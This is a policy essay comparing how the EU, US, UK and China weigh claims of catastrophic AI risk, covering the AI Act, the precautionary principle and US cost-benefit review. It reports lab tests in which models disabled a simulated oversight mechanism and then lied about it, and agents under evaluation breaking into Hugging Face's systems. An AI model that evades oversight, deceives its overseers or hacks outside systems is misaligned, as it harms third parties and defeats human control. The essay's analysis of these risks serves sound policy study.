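# How the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and China weigh claims of catastrophic AI risk

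## The risk claim and the four governments that hear it

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death, the collapse of essential systems or a lasting loss of human control. Scientists and some heads of AI companies have warned governments of this risk, especially since 2023, and governments have had to judge it with procedures they designed for chemicals, food, roads and war. The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and China each have an established way of deciding whether an uncertain harm justifies government action. Officials trained in one approach will look for evidence that officials trained in another may not need.

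### The testimony

The closest thing the four governments have to shared evidence is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report, and the UK government's AI Security Institute hosts its secretariat. The second and latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the UK and China, nominated members of its advisory panel. The United States was not among them, and although it commented on drafts, it declined to back the final text.

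The subject is general-purpose AI, especially frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The evidence of misuse is strongest for crime that is already happening. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers use these systems in cyber operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues cannot tell whether attackers or defenders gain more from this. On biological weapons, they report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. The tests established neither that the models were safe nor that they were dangerous, so an official can read the results either way.

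Malfunctions include invented legal citations and bad medical advice; in one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. The stakes are higher with AI agents because they act directly on other systems, leaving people fewer chances to step in. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues argue that for this to happen, a system would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Some of this behavior has appeared in laboratory tests, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done.

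The writers graded their confidence by the kind of evidence. They found robust empirical support for harms from AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, while risks from future capabilities rested on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, and noted that experts disagreed about the scenario, with some finding human extinction plausible and others dismissing the whole idea. They also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a clean test result is weaker evidence than it once was.

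Their evidence stops before December 2025, and their judgement about current systems is now dated. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had now occurred together in a real system. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, so its brief is more an update to the testimony than independent support for it.

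Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments that must decide before the evidence is complete. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about harm arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench a measure that does not work or that causes harm itself, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The UN panel made much the same point in its preliminary report of July 2026. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported it in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) and included Bengio's statement that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The report then informed a meeting in Geneva to which, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the UN convened all 193 member states.

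The Safety Report does not rank the dilemma's two mistakes or make policy recommendations. Bengio has been less reserved when speaking for himself. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council, where Britain, China, the United States and France hold permanent seats, that it faced an unprecedented threat. He said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that the companies building the most powerful systems admit to catastrophic risks and offer no convincing technical solutions. Governments have therefore heard the claim from Bengio both as a cautious synthesis and as a call to act.

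### The parts an official will test

An official cannot assess the claim that "AI may be catastrophic" without specifying how the technology would cause harm, how likely that harm is, how large the loss would be, when it would occur, and what effect the proposed measure would have.

The Safety Report is strongest on the causal path. For a biological weapon, the path starts with information, continues through help with failed laboratory steps, and ends with materials and production. Researchers test the early steps with uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. A recent study found substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon, whereas earlier studies had found small effects or none. Researchers use stand-ins because the real tasks could breach national security law or the weapons treaties, so the last steps, obtaining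 the materials and making the weapon work, remain largely a matter of argument. For loss of control, experts disagree about which capabilities would be enough, and at what level. Even a real incident does not settle the causal path. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws two lessons from the Hugging Face breach, and they call for different remedies. The immediate lesson is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, and the graver one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

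There is no agreed probability for any of the catastrophes. Bengio and colleagues instead cite forecasts of how fast AI will advance. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that the next few years would see six years' worth of AI progress in two. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. The two groups differ by a factor of two and a half on the speed of progress, and no figure links that speed to the probability of catastrophe. Experts have also estimated that probability directly, but it is disputed whether their estimates can fill the gap.

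Claims of catastrophic AI risk describe the size of the loss in words, without a scale of deaths or financial losses. The most severe outcomes are the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, which some experts take seriously. Developers have not supplied such a scale either, and their published safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power.

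The timing is nearly as uncertain. For the Safety Report, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up four scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from a standstill to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work. All four are considered plausible, but none has been assigned a probability. The length of software task that an AI agent can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019, but this trend measures capability and doesn't show when a harm would occur.

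The evidence is thinnest on how well measures to reduce risk work, yet a proposed rule must rest on that evidence. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but nobody has shown how far such frameworks reduce risk in practice, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly. Attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they did, but still at a relatively high rate. New laws in the EU and California are too recent to judge. Bengio and colleagues list among their evidence gaps how to measure the severity, prevalence and timeframe of emerging risks, and how far they can be mitigated in the real world. A minister could accept every finding about danger and still have no estimate of how many lives a licensing scheme would save.

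### Basic concepts, on a frozen lake

A small example helps show the tools that officials use on such claims. In a hypothetical town, 10,000 people skate on a lake every winter, and a century of records shows that on average one skater drowns every ten years. This is risk in the strict sense. Nobody knows who will drown or when, but everyone can agree that the odds are 1 in 100,000 for each skater each winter. Then a factory upstream asks to release warm water into the lake. The old records no longer apply, the engineers disagree about the ice, and no data can settle their disagreement. This is deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty by economists, in which no agreed probabilities exist.

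Before the factory, the council can calculate whether wardens are worth their cost. Suppose each skater would pay $50 to remove that 1-in-100,000 chance of drowning. Together they would pay $500,000 to avoid a tenth of a death, or $5 million per death. This figure, called the value of a statistical life, measures what many people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the worth of any particular person. Expected value multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so the expected loss from drowning is 0.1 × $5 million, or $500,000 a winter. Wardens who halve the danger are worth $250,000 a winter. If they cost $200,000, they pass a cost-benefit analysis, which compares all the effects of a measure, in money where possible.

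Officials give less weight to benefits that arrive later. With a discount rate r, they treat a benefit V that comes after t years as worth V/(1 + r)^t today. At the town's figure of $5 million, preventing a death in 50 years is worth about $1.86 million now at a rate of 2% and $436,000 at 5%, though the facts about the ice are the same in both cases. Over five years, the 5% rate reduces the value by only about a fifth. Discounting therefore matters much more to someone who expects an AI catastrophe late in the century than to someone who expects it by 2030.

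If the warm water flows, the council has no probability to multiply. It may write only that the ice could give way under a crowd. That is an unquantified harm, one that an official analysis describes in words because nobody has estimated its probability, size or money value. The council can still use break-even analysis to work out how likely a collapse must be to justify closing the lake. If closure costs $1 million a winter in lost trade, and a collapse would drown 200 people, a loss of $1 billion on the town's figures, closure pays for itself when the chance of collapse is at least 1 in 1,000. This doesn't give the council a probability, but engineers who cannot agree on one may be able to agree on whether it is above or below 1 in 1,000.

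If they cannot agree even on that, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Two towns with the same engineers and the same data will decide differently if one requires the factory owner to show that the ice will hold and the other requires the council to show that it will break. The first town keeps the warm water out of the lake, and the second lets it in.

Past records are little help in estimating the risk of loss of control. They are a better guide to AI-assisted fraud, although systematic data on how common and severe such harms are remain scarce as well.

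### Rules, spending and security action

What officials have to show also depends on what they want to do. A binding rule makes other people bear costs under threat of a penalty. In Brussels, Washington and London officials normally prepare an impact assessment for a major rule, a document that sets out its expected effects and those of the alternatives. They consult, and a company that objects can often go to court. Here every part of the claim comes under pressure. The EU AI Act is a rule of this kind, as is California's SB 53, which requires developers to disclose information about their safety frameworks and to report incidents. (The Act's term "systemic risk" means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues use the same words for something else, the effects of widespread use on jobs and human autonomy.)

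A claim of catastrophic risk needs less support to justify spending public money than to justify restricting developers. When the UK funds its AI Security Institute, no developer has to change a product, and ministers can cut the budget later. Officials still have to show that the money would not do more good elsewhere. But the lack of a probability estimate for catastrophe is a weaker objection to research than to a ban, because the research is meant to reduce that uncertainty.

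Governments act faster and disclose less when they act on national security grounds. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI limited the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #77* (2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that the government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over their cyber capabilities. Because a request to hold back a model is not a regulation, an agency can make one without publishing a comparison of costs and benefits. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks in *AISN #79* (2026), chose not to release it. Outsiders cannot tell from an unreleased framework which parts of the risk claim officials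 tested, or how thoroughly.

A government that makes no rule has not necessarily rejected the warning. The official manuals are also not fully comparable, because the American one governs regulations and the British one developed around public spending.

The European Union's precautionary principle allows action against a serious possible harm even without full scientific certainty. US agencies that propose a significant rule weigh its costs against its benefits under Circular A-4, an instruction from the White House budget office. UK officials follow the Treasury's Green Book, comparing options by their value to society and recording effects they cannot express in money. China's party-state treats development and security as joint aims, and its leadership decides the balance between them.

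## The European Union: acting before the evidence is complete

European officials drew part of their case for acting early from the response to BSE, a cattle disease. In March 1996 the European Commission banned exports of British beef because BSE might be causing a fatal brain disease in people, though nobody had proved the link. Two years later the European Court of Justice upheld the ban. It held that EU institutions may take protective measures when the existence or extent of a risk to human health is uncertain, without waiting for the danger to become fully apparent.

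The European Commission then turned this reasoning into a general method in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The document is guidance and changes no law, but it is the EU's own account of when precaution is justified. Its best argument is that in some cases a regulator who waits for proof will act too late to prevent the harm. Some effects appear only ten or twenty years after exposure, or in a later generation. Cause and effect are hardest to prove in these cases, yet the harm can be prevented only at the time of exposure. The Commission adds that a society is entitled to choose how much risk it will bear, and that health matters more than money in that choice.

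The Commission intended precaution to protect the environment and the health of people, animals and plants. In November 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance, ruling on slimming drugs, described precaution as a general principle covering public health, safety and the environment. A pandemic engineered with an AI model's help would easily fall within that description, but a gradual loss of human control fits less well, at least until it threatens lives.

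### From a suspicion to a measure

The Communication allows officials to rely on precaution only after they have identified a potentially harmful effect, obtained a scientific evaluation as complete as the data allow, and found that the evaluation cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. The scientists should try to identify the hazard, describe how severe its effects are, estimate who is exposed to it, and use these findings to judge the probability and severity of harm.

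Part of that exercise can be done for AI-assisted biological weapons. The hazard is clear, past epidemics show how severe the harm could be, and uplift studies measure part of the help a model gives. Less of it can be done for loss of control. Scientists assessing a toxic chemical look for a relationship between dose and effect, but nobody can say how much danger a given level of AI capability produces.

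The European Commission holds that officials should not use the lack of a proven causal link or a quantified probability to justify doing nothing. It also holds that they should take account of minority scientific views if the scientists who hold them are credible and reputable. Both points favour those who warn of an AI catastrophe, because they mean officials can consider a harm that has not been quantified and a warning that many experts reject.

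The Commission then treats whether to act as a political decision, separate from the science. Officials consider what level of risk society finds acceptable, and may respond with a ban, a research programme, a public warning or no action. Both funding research on loss of control and stopping a training run would count as precaution. Any binding measure must meet further conditions, which the Commission applies to all risk management, even when the evidence is thin.

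Proportionality is the EU legal test that a measure must be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. In the Communication the aim is the "chosen level of protection", so politicians choose the level first and officials then fit the measure to it. Critics fairly object that almost any measure is proportionate if the chosen level is high enough. The Commission does set some limits, saying that officials should not aim for zero risk and should consider less restrictive alternatives that would give the same protection. A total ban may be the only possible response in some cases, even if it would be excessive in others.

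Measures must also be non-discriminatory and consistent with those in comparable fields where the data are complete. The consistency requirement is awkward to apply to AI because someone has to choose which fields are comparable. Frontier models are regulated more lightly than new medicines but more heavily than other software.

Officials have to compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, in the short and the long term. The comparison should include an economic cost-benefit analysis where that is "appropriate and possible", but it also covers how well the options work and whether the public accepts them. European officials must therefore consider costs even when acting as a precaution, but they do not have to put a money value on the harm before they act.

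A precautionary measure lasts as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk remains too high for society to accept. Officials should amend or repeal it in response to new findings, not on a fixed date. Who must produce those findings depends on the product. For medicines, pesticides and food additives, EU law reverses the burden of proof and treats a substance as hazardous until the company has done the scientific work to show otherwise. Where no approval procedure exists, consumers or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission allows officials to shift the burden to the producer case by case, but refuses to make that a general rule.

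### Between proof and conjecture

The EU treaties mention the precautionary principle only in Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which replaced the article that the Commission quoted in 2000. Article 191 bases environmental policy on the principle without defining it. It also requires the EU to take account of the available scientific data and the potential benefits and costs of action or inaction. Officials and judges must decide how precaution fits with weighing those benefits and costs, because the treaty does not specify this.

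The leading judgment is Pfizer, case T-13/99, which the Court of First Instance decided in September 2002. The EU had withdrawn permission for virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to speed growth. Officials feared that bacteria would become resistant to it, spread to humans and make related medicines less effective. The EU's own scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not justify a ban. Pfizer, the producer, argued that the institutions had made errors in the risk assessment and misapplied the precautionary principle. The Court rejected all its claims (UN Environment Programme case summary, 2002).

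The judges still require some evidence. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case law, quotes their test. Institutions do not need conclusive scientific evidence that the risk is real or that its effects would be serious, but they cannot base a preventive measure on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning scientifically unverified conjecture. Before acting, they must have a risk assessment covering the probability and severity of the harm. They may depart from their scientific advisers' opinion, as they did over virginiamycin, if they give reasons of comparable scientific weight.

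A bare statement that AI might end humanity would fail this test. The claim that a given model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work would probably pass, since researchers have measured such help on stand-in tasks. The claim that humans could lose control of AI falls in between, because the evidence supports the early steps of the argument but not yet the final one. Evidence too weak to justify a ban may well justify a duty to test and report. The EU courts also defer to the institutions on such choices and step in only for a manifest error, a misuse of power or a clear excess of discretion.

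### A catastrophic risk in a market law

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) rests on Articles 16 and 114 of the treaty, which cover data protection and the internal market, rather than on Article 191, and its own articles do not invoke the precautionary principle. Precaution can still enter indirectly, because Article 114 requires the Commission to take a high level of protection as the basis for proposals on health and safety. Teichmann (2025), in *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the Act's risk tiers as an attempt to reconcile precaution with proportionality. This is a reasonable account of the Act's structure, but it is a scholar's interpretation.

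When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the draft had no rules for frontier models. It regulated uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and the accompanying impact assessment covered these uses. Officials compared options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory rules for every AI system. They estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, with up to €7,500 more for verification. They described the benefits, such as fewer injuries and rights violations, mostly without figures.

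OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, were still working on the text. Parliament added duties for the underlying models in June 2023, and in December negotiators agreed on stricter duties for models with systemic risk. Neither institution published an impact assessment of the new chapter. Under a 2016 agreement on law-making, they are expected to assess their own substantial amendments only when they think it appropriate and necessary. As far as the public record shows, nobody estimated the chapter's costs before it became law. The 2021 figures can't fill that gap because they were for a €170,000 product, not a frontier model.

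This is a weakness by the standards of the Commission's own guidance from 2000. Nobody could have put a credible value on avoiding an AI catastrophe, but officials could have estimated what testing, documentation and delayed releases would cost a handful of large companies, and used that figure to run a break-even analysis.

In September 2023, in the middle of the negotiations, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen publicly cited the risk of extinction as a reason for governing AI. In her State of the Union speech, she quoted the one-sentence statement in which scientists and heads of AI companies had ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. She gave no probability for the catastrophe and did not say that one was needed. She called for guardrails and for an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. She also promoted the European industry, offering start-ups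 access to the EU's supercomputers. The speech cannot have created the model rules, because Parliament had voted for its version three months earlier.

The Act's legal test is "systemic risk", not "extinction" or "catastrophe". The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread at scale across the value chain. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The test refers to the market because of the Act's legal basis, with the odd result that EU law treats a threat to human survival as something that affects trade. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" matters more in practice, because it lets the Commission act before any harm has occurred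 but excludes dangers for which nobody can describe a plausible path to harm.

Recital 110 of the European Union's *AI Act* is the part of the law closest to the scientists' testimony. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that international work has identified. A recital explains a law's purpose and imposes no duty by itself, but officials and courts use it to interpret the articles that do.

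The Commission does not have to show that a particular model is dangerous before the stricter duties apply. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act (2024), it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A company can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to make the case. The threshold is a crude measure of danger because it counts an input to training rather than measuring harm, but anyone with the training records can check it before release. It will also become outdated as developers learn to get more capability from less computation. A recital of the Act therefore calls for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with benchmarks, and Article 51 obliges the Commission to update it when necessary.

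Article 55 of the AI Act (2024) sets out the duties. A provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the market, must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate "possible" systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft, but it does not need a licence. Frontier AI therefore falls between the two arrangements in the Communication. The company has to produce the evidence, as a drug maker does, but an unresolved risk does not automatically keep the product off the market.

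### What precaution requires of a company

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk is acceptable. Independent experts worked on those questions in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the testimony to governments, chaired one of the working groups and so helped write the European response to that testimony.

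The chapter names the precautionary principle, which the Act does not. Companies that sign it recognise the principle's importance, particularly for systemic risks that the data do not yet allow them to assess fully. When identifying risks, signatories should therefore extrapolate from current adoption rates and the direction of research, and a developer must look beyond what its present model does if the trend points to something worse.

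Suppose a company is training a model that gives a novice only slight help with dangerous biology. It must first look for systemic risks and write scenarios of how they could arise. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. The company must include loss of control even if it finds the idea far-fetched.

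For each of these risks, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The next tier for biology might be "guides a novice through most of the laboratory work". The company estimates when it will have a model that reaches that tier and says beforehand what safeguards it would then need. It also estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Samwald and colleagues accept a percentage and a sum in euros, but they also accept "unlikely" and "high impact", so a company has to make a judgement even when it is deeply uncertain.

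The company then adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for later gains in capability, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and safeguards that somebody might get around. If the risk is unacceptable, or is likely to become so soon, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model. Before release, it sends a report to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. The report justifies the decision and names the conditions under which the justification would fail. The company must reassess its whole framework at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or near miss that suggests the risks have become unacceptable.

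This is a clever way to meet the Court's requirement in Pfizer that a risk assessment come before a preventive measure. For frontier AI, the assessment is itself most of what the law requires. The EU can impose it on fairly limited evidence because the burden on companies is modest compared with a ban, and because the assessments should produce the evidence needed for a stronger measure.

Each company sets its own limits on risk, which is the Code's weak point. The Code sets no common limit on the probability of mass death and doesn't fix the size of the safety margin. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to find the risk acceptable, and regulators have to rely on its written justification, outside evaluators and their own ability to spot a bad argument. The Code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in July 2025. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*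 page presents the chapter as a means of complying with the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet Article 55 by other means it can defend.

### The pressure to compete

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed the rules for foundation models, arguing that developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with the American developers. The rules were adopted anyway, but they were lighter than Parliament had wanted and reserved the heaviest duties for the most capable models.

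Competitiveness then moved to the centre of EU policy. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report to the Commission in which he blamed part of Europe's weakness in technology on the volume and inconsistency of its rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

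The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for AI in areas such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. According to its recitals, technical standards and national authorities were late, and keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

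The amendments left the rules that define systemic risk, set out when it is presumed and regulate it as they were in 2024, and changed nothing between Articles 50 and 56. The one relevant change is that the Commission lost its power to approve a code of practice by a legal act, which could have given the Code general validity across the EU. Companies may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but following one creates no legal presumption that they have complied.

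The EU delayed rules against harms that people can document today, such as biased hiring tools, but kept the rules against harms that may never happen. This does not easily fit a simple account of industry pressure beating precaution, though the EU may have had practical reasons rather than precautionary ones. The high-risk rules depended on unfinished standards and would have burdened thousands of firms, many of them European. The model rules already had a code of practice and bind few companies, so postponing them would have saved European businesses little.

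### Enforcement since August 2026

The model rules were already binding in their first year, but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and order corrective measures. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models started with 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), a small number to check the safety arguments of the world's largest AI developers. The Omnibus directs the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, but subject to the usual budget procedure.

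The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, describes a change from the cooperative supervision of the first year.

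By then the Commission already had a test case, the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint concerns a central part of the European design, which depends on companies to tell the regulator what has gone wrong.

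On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with actual incidents. By mid-October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

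The same report questioned whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The doubt arises because the Act is an internal-market law, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If an agent escapes during testing, before its model is on sale, the company can argue that the Act does not apply. The Commission can reply that, under recital 110, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle, and that signatories of the Code have promised to manage them during development. The Commission's argument is stronger if the model, or a version of it, is already on sale in Europe.

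For anyone worried about loss of control, this is the most serious gap in the European rules. The Communication argues that officials must act at the moment of exposure. For an ordinary product that moment is the sale, but an AI agent that can attack other systems from inside a laboratory exposes people to harm earlier, when the wording of a market law least clearly applies.

### Precaution as a label

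A sceptic could argue from all this that precaution explains very little, and that EU politicians decide what to regulate for ordinary political reasons and cite the principle afterwards, if at all. The Commission partly concedes the point. It calls the decision to act "eminently political", and one stated aim of its Communication was to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism. Comparative studies have also found that neither Europe nor the United States is more precautionary about every risk, so the principle alone cannot determine which dangers officials choose to regulate.

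Legal scholars have made a related criticism of the AI Act. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, traced how the EU drafted the Act and found that empirical knowledge played a relatively small part, while the main standards were the Union's values and consistency with existing EU law. Ebers, in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that the EU should regulate AI according to risk but argues that important provisions of the Act do not. In an earlier version, Ebers (2024) listed a missing risk-benefit analysis and limited reliance on evidence among the Act's faults, and asked whether the rules for general-purpose models contradict the risk-based approach altogether. The lack of a cost estimate for the chapter on these models supports this criticism, as does the fact that legislators turned to them in earnest after ChatGPT had made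 them widely known.

The charge of protectionism is weaker. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules partly to protect European developers, which they would hardly have done if they had expected the rules to protect those developers from American competition. The suspicion is still natural, because most of the companies that train the largest models are American.

The sceptic is right about why the EU chose to regulate frontier models when it did. Precaution has more to do with what officials had to prove after making that choice. They wrote duties for a harm that nobody had measured, required companies to produce the evidence, and did not have to show that expected benefits exceeded costs. The Act did not need to contain the words "precautionary principle" for this, because the EU already regulated this way and the courts accept the practice.

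So far the Commission has made its strongest statements after incidents, when responding takes little precaution. An order to withdraw a model that has harmed nobody, based only on a risk assessment, would better test its willingness to act early. The Commission has had the power to issue such an order since August 2026. The company could challenge the order in court, and the judges would then have to decide whether laboratory evidence about an AI model is enough to show that a risk is more than purely hypothetical.

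## The United States: weighing costs and benefits under Circular A-4

A US agency that proposes a major rule must show that the risk is real, estimate the rule's benefits and costs, and conclude that the benefits justify the costs. The White House reviews this comparison before the agency publishes the rule. EU officials also compare costs and benefits, but in the US the comparison is the core of the case for a rule, and a harm that nobody can measure is hard to include in it.

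### The case for counting

In 2005 the Federal Aviation Administration decided not to require child seats for infants on aircraft. The seats would have saved a few babies in accidents, but parents would have had to buy tickets for children who could otherwise fly free on a lap. The agency expected some families to drive instead, which is much more dangerous, and estimated that the rule would have increased deaths overall. It would have missed this effect if it had considered only the risk of holding a baby during a crash.

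Cost-benefit analysis makes officials look for such losses before they act. It restrains the fear of vivid disasters, which can lead a government to spend far more on preventing one death than on preventing others that get less attention. It also restrains favouritism, because companies sometimes ask for rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford, and an estimate of what those rules would cost customers makes it harder to present the request as public safety. The same check would apply to a frontier AI developer that supported licensing.

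The method can favour stricter regulation. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol. Economists at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then calculated that the benefits of removing most of the lead would be several times larger than the costs, and in 1985 the agency tightened the limits sharply.

In *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025), Jeffrey Clark, as acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies that when they lift a restriction, they should count the full value of what it had prevented, meaning the gains to consumers and producers minus any fixed costs. By the same logic, the cost of holding back a frontier model for a year includes the medical research and everyday help it would have provided in that time. Political debate easily overlooks such losses because the people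 affected, such as patients whose cures arrive late, don't know that the rule is the reason.

An agency that works on only one danger may also lose sight of the others. Graham and Noe (2026) count a "societal well-being perspective" among the benefits of central review. John Graham ran the review office when it issued the guidance described below, so he is defending his own work, but the point is reasonable.

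Environmental groups have long disputed that cost-benefit analysis is neutral. In comments on the draft guidance, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) argued that it is inherently biased towards underestimating benefits and overstating costs. Companies know their costs and have a reason to exaggerate them, while scientists may need decades to measure the harm that a rule prevents. The imbalance could be extreme with AI, because a developer can estimate the cost of a testing team precisely, but nobody can do the same for the benefit of avoiding a loss of human control.

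### Executive Order 12866 and OIRA

In 1981, Ronald Reagan made comparing costs and benefits a general requirement, ordering agencies to regulate only if the economic benefits outweighed the costs (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, 2026). Bill Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force. It requires that benefits "justify" the costs, a softer word than "outweigh", and that agencies also consider effects that are hard to quantify. An agency may therefore adopt a rule whose monetary costs exceed its monetary benefits if it gives good reasons.

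The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), applies the order. An agency sends OIRA its draft of any significant rule, and OIRA normally has up to 90 days to review it, consult other departments and ask for changes. It can also return the draft for more analysis.

Only the most important rules need a full analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives. Under the current test, set out in OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a rule qualifies if it will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or if it will materially harm the economy, a sector of it, jobs, competition, the environment, public health or certain other interests. Joe Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, and Donald Trump returned it to $100 million in 2025. A licensing scheme for frontier models would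 almost certainly qualify, since delaying one successful product by a few weeks could cost its developer $100 million. A requirement that a handful of companies file safety reports might not qualify, though OIRA could still call it significant because it raised novel legal or policy issues. In that case, the agency writing the rule could do a simpler assessment.

Until recently, independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission were outside the system. Trump's Executive Order 14215 brought them in, and OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) requires them to submit their draft rules before publication. The system does not cover Congress, which can pass a law on AI without a cost-benefit analysis.

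The courts place a further burden of proof on the agencies. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia, because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had not first shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. Under the leading opinion, the agency did not need to give an exact probability and could make cautious assumptions if a body of reputable science supported them. The case concerned one statute and would not bind an AI regulator directly. Still, "significant" is a higher bar than the European judges set in Pfizer, where the risk only had to be more than hypothetical.

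### An uncertain harm under the 2003 text

OMB gives analysts detailed instructions in Circular A-4, issued in September 2003. Graham (2004), in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*, told departments to apply it to major proposed rules from January 2004 and to major final rules a year later. The circular is back in force after a short interruption.

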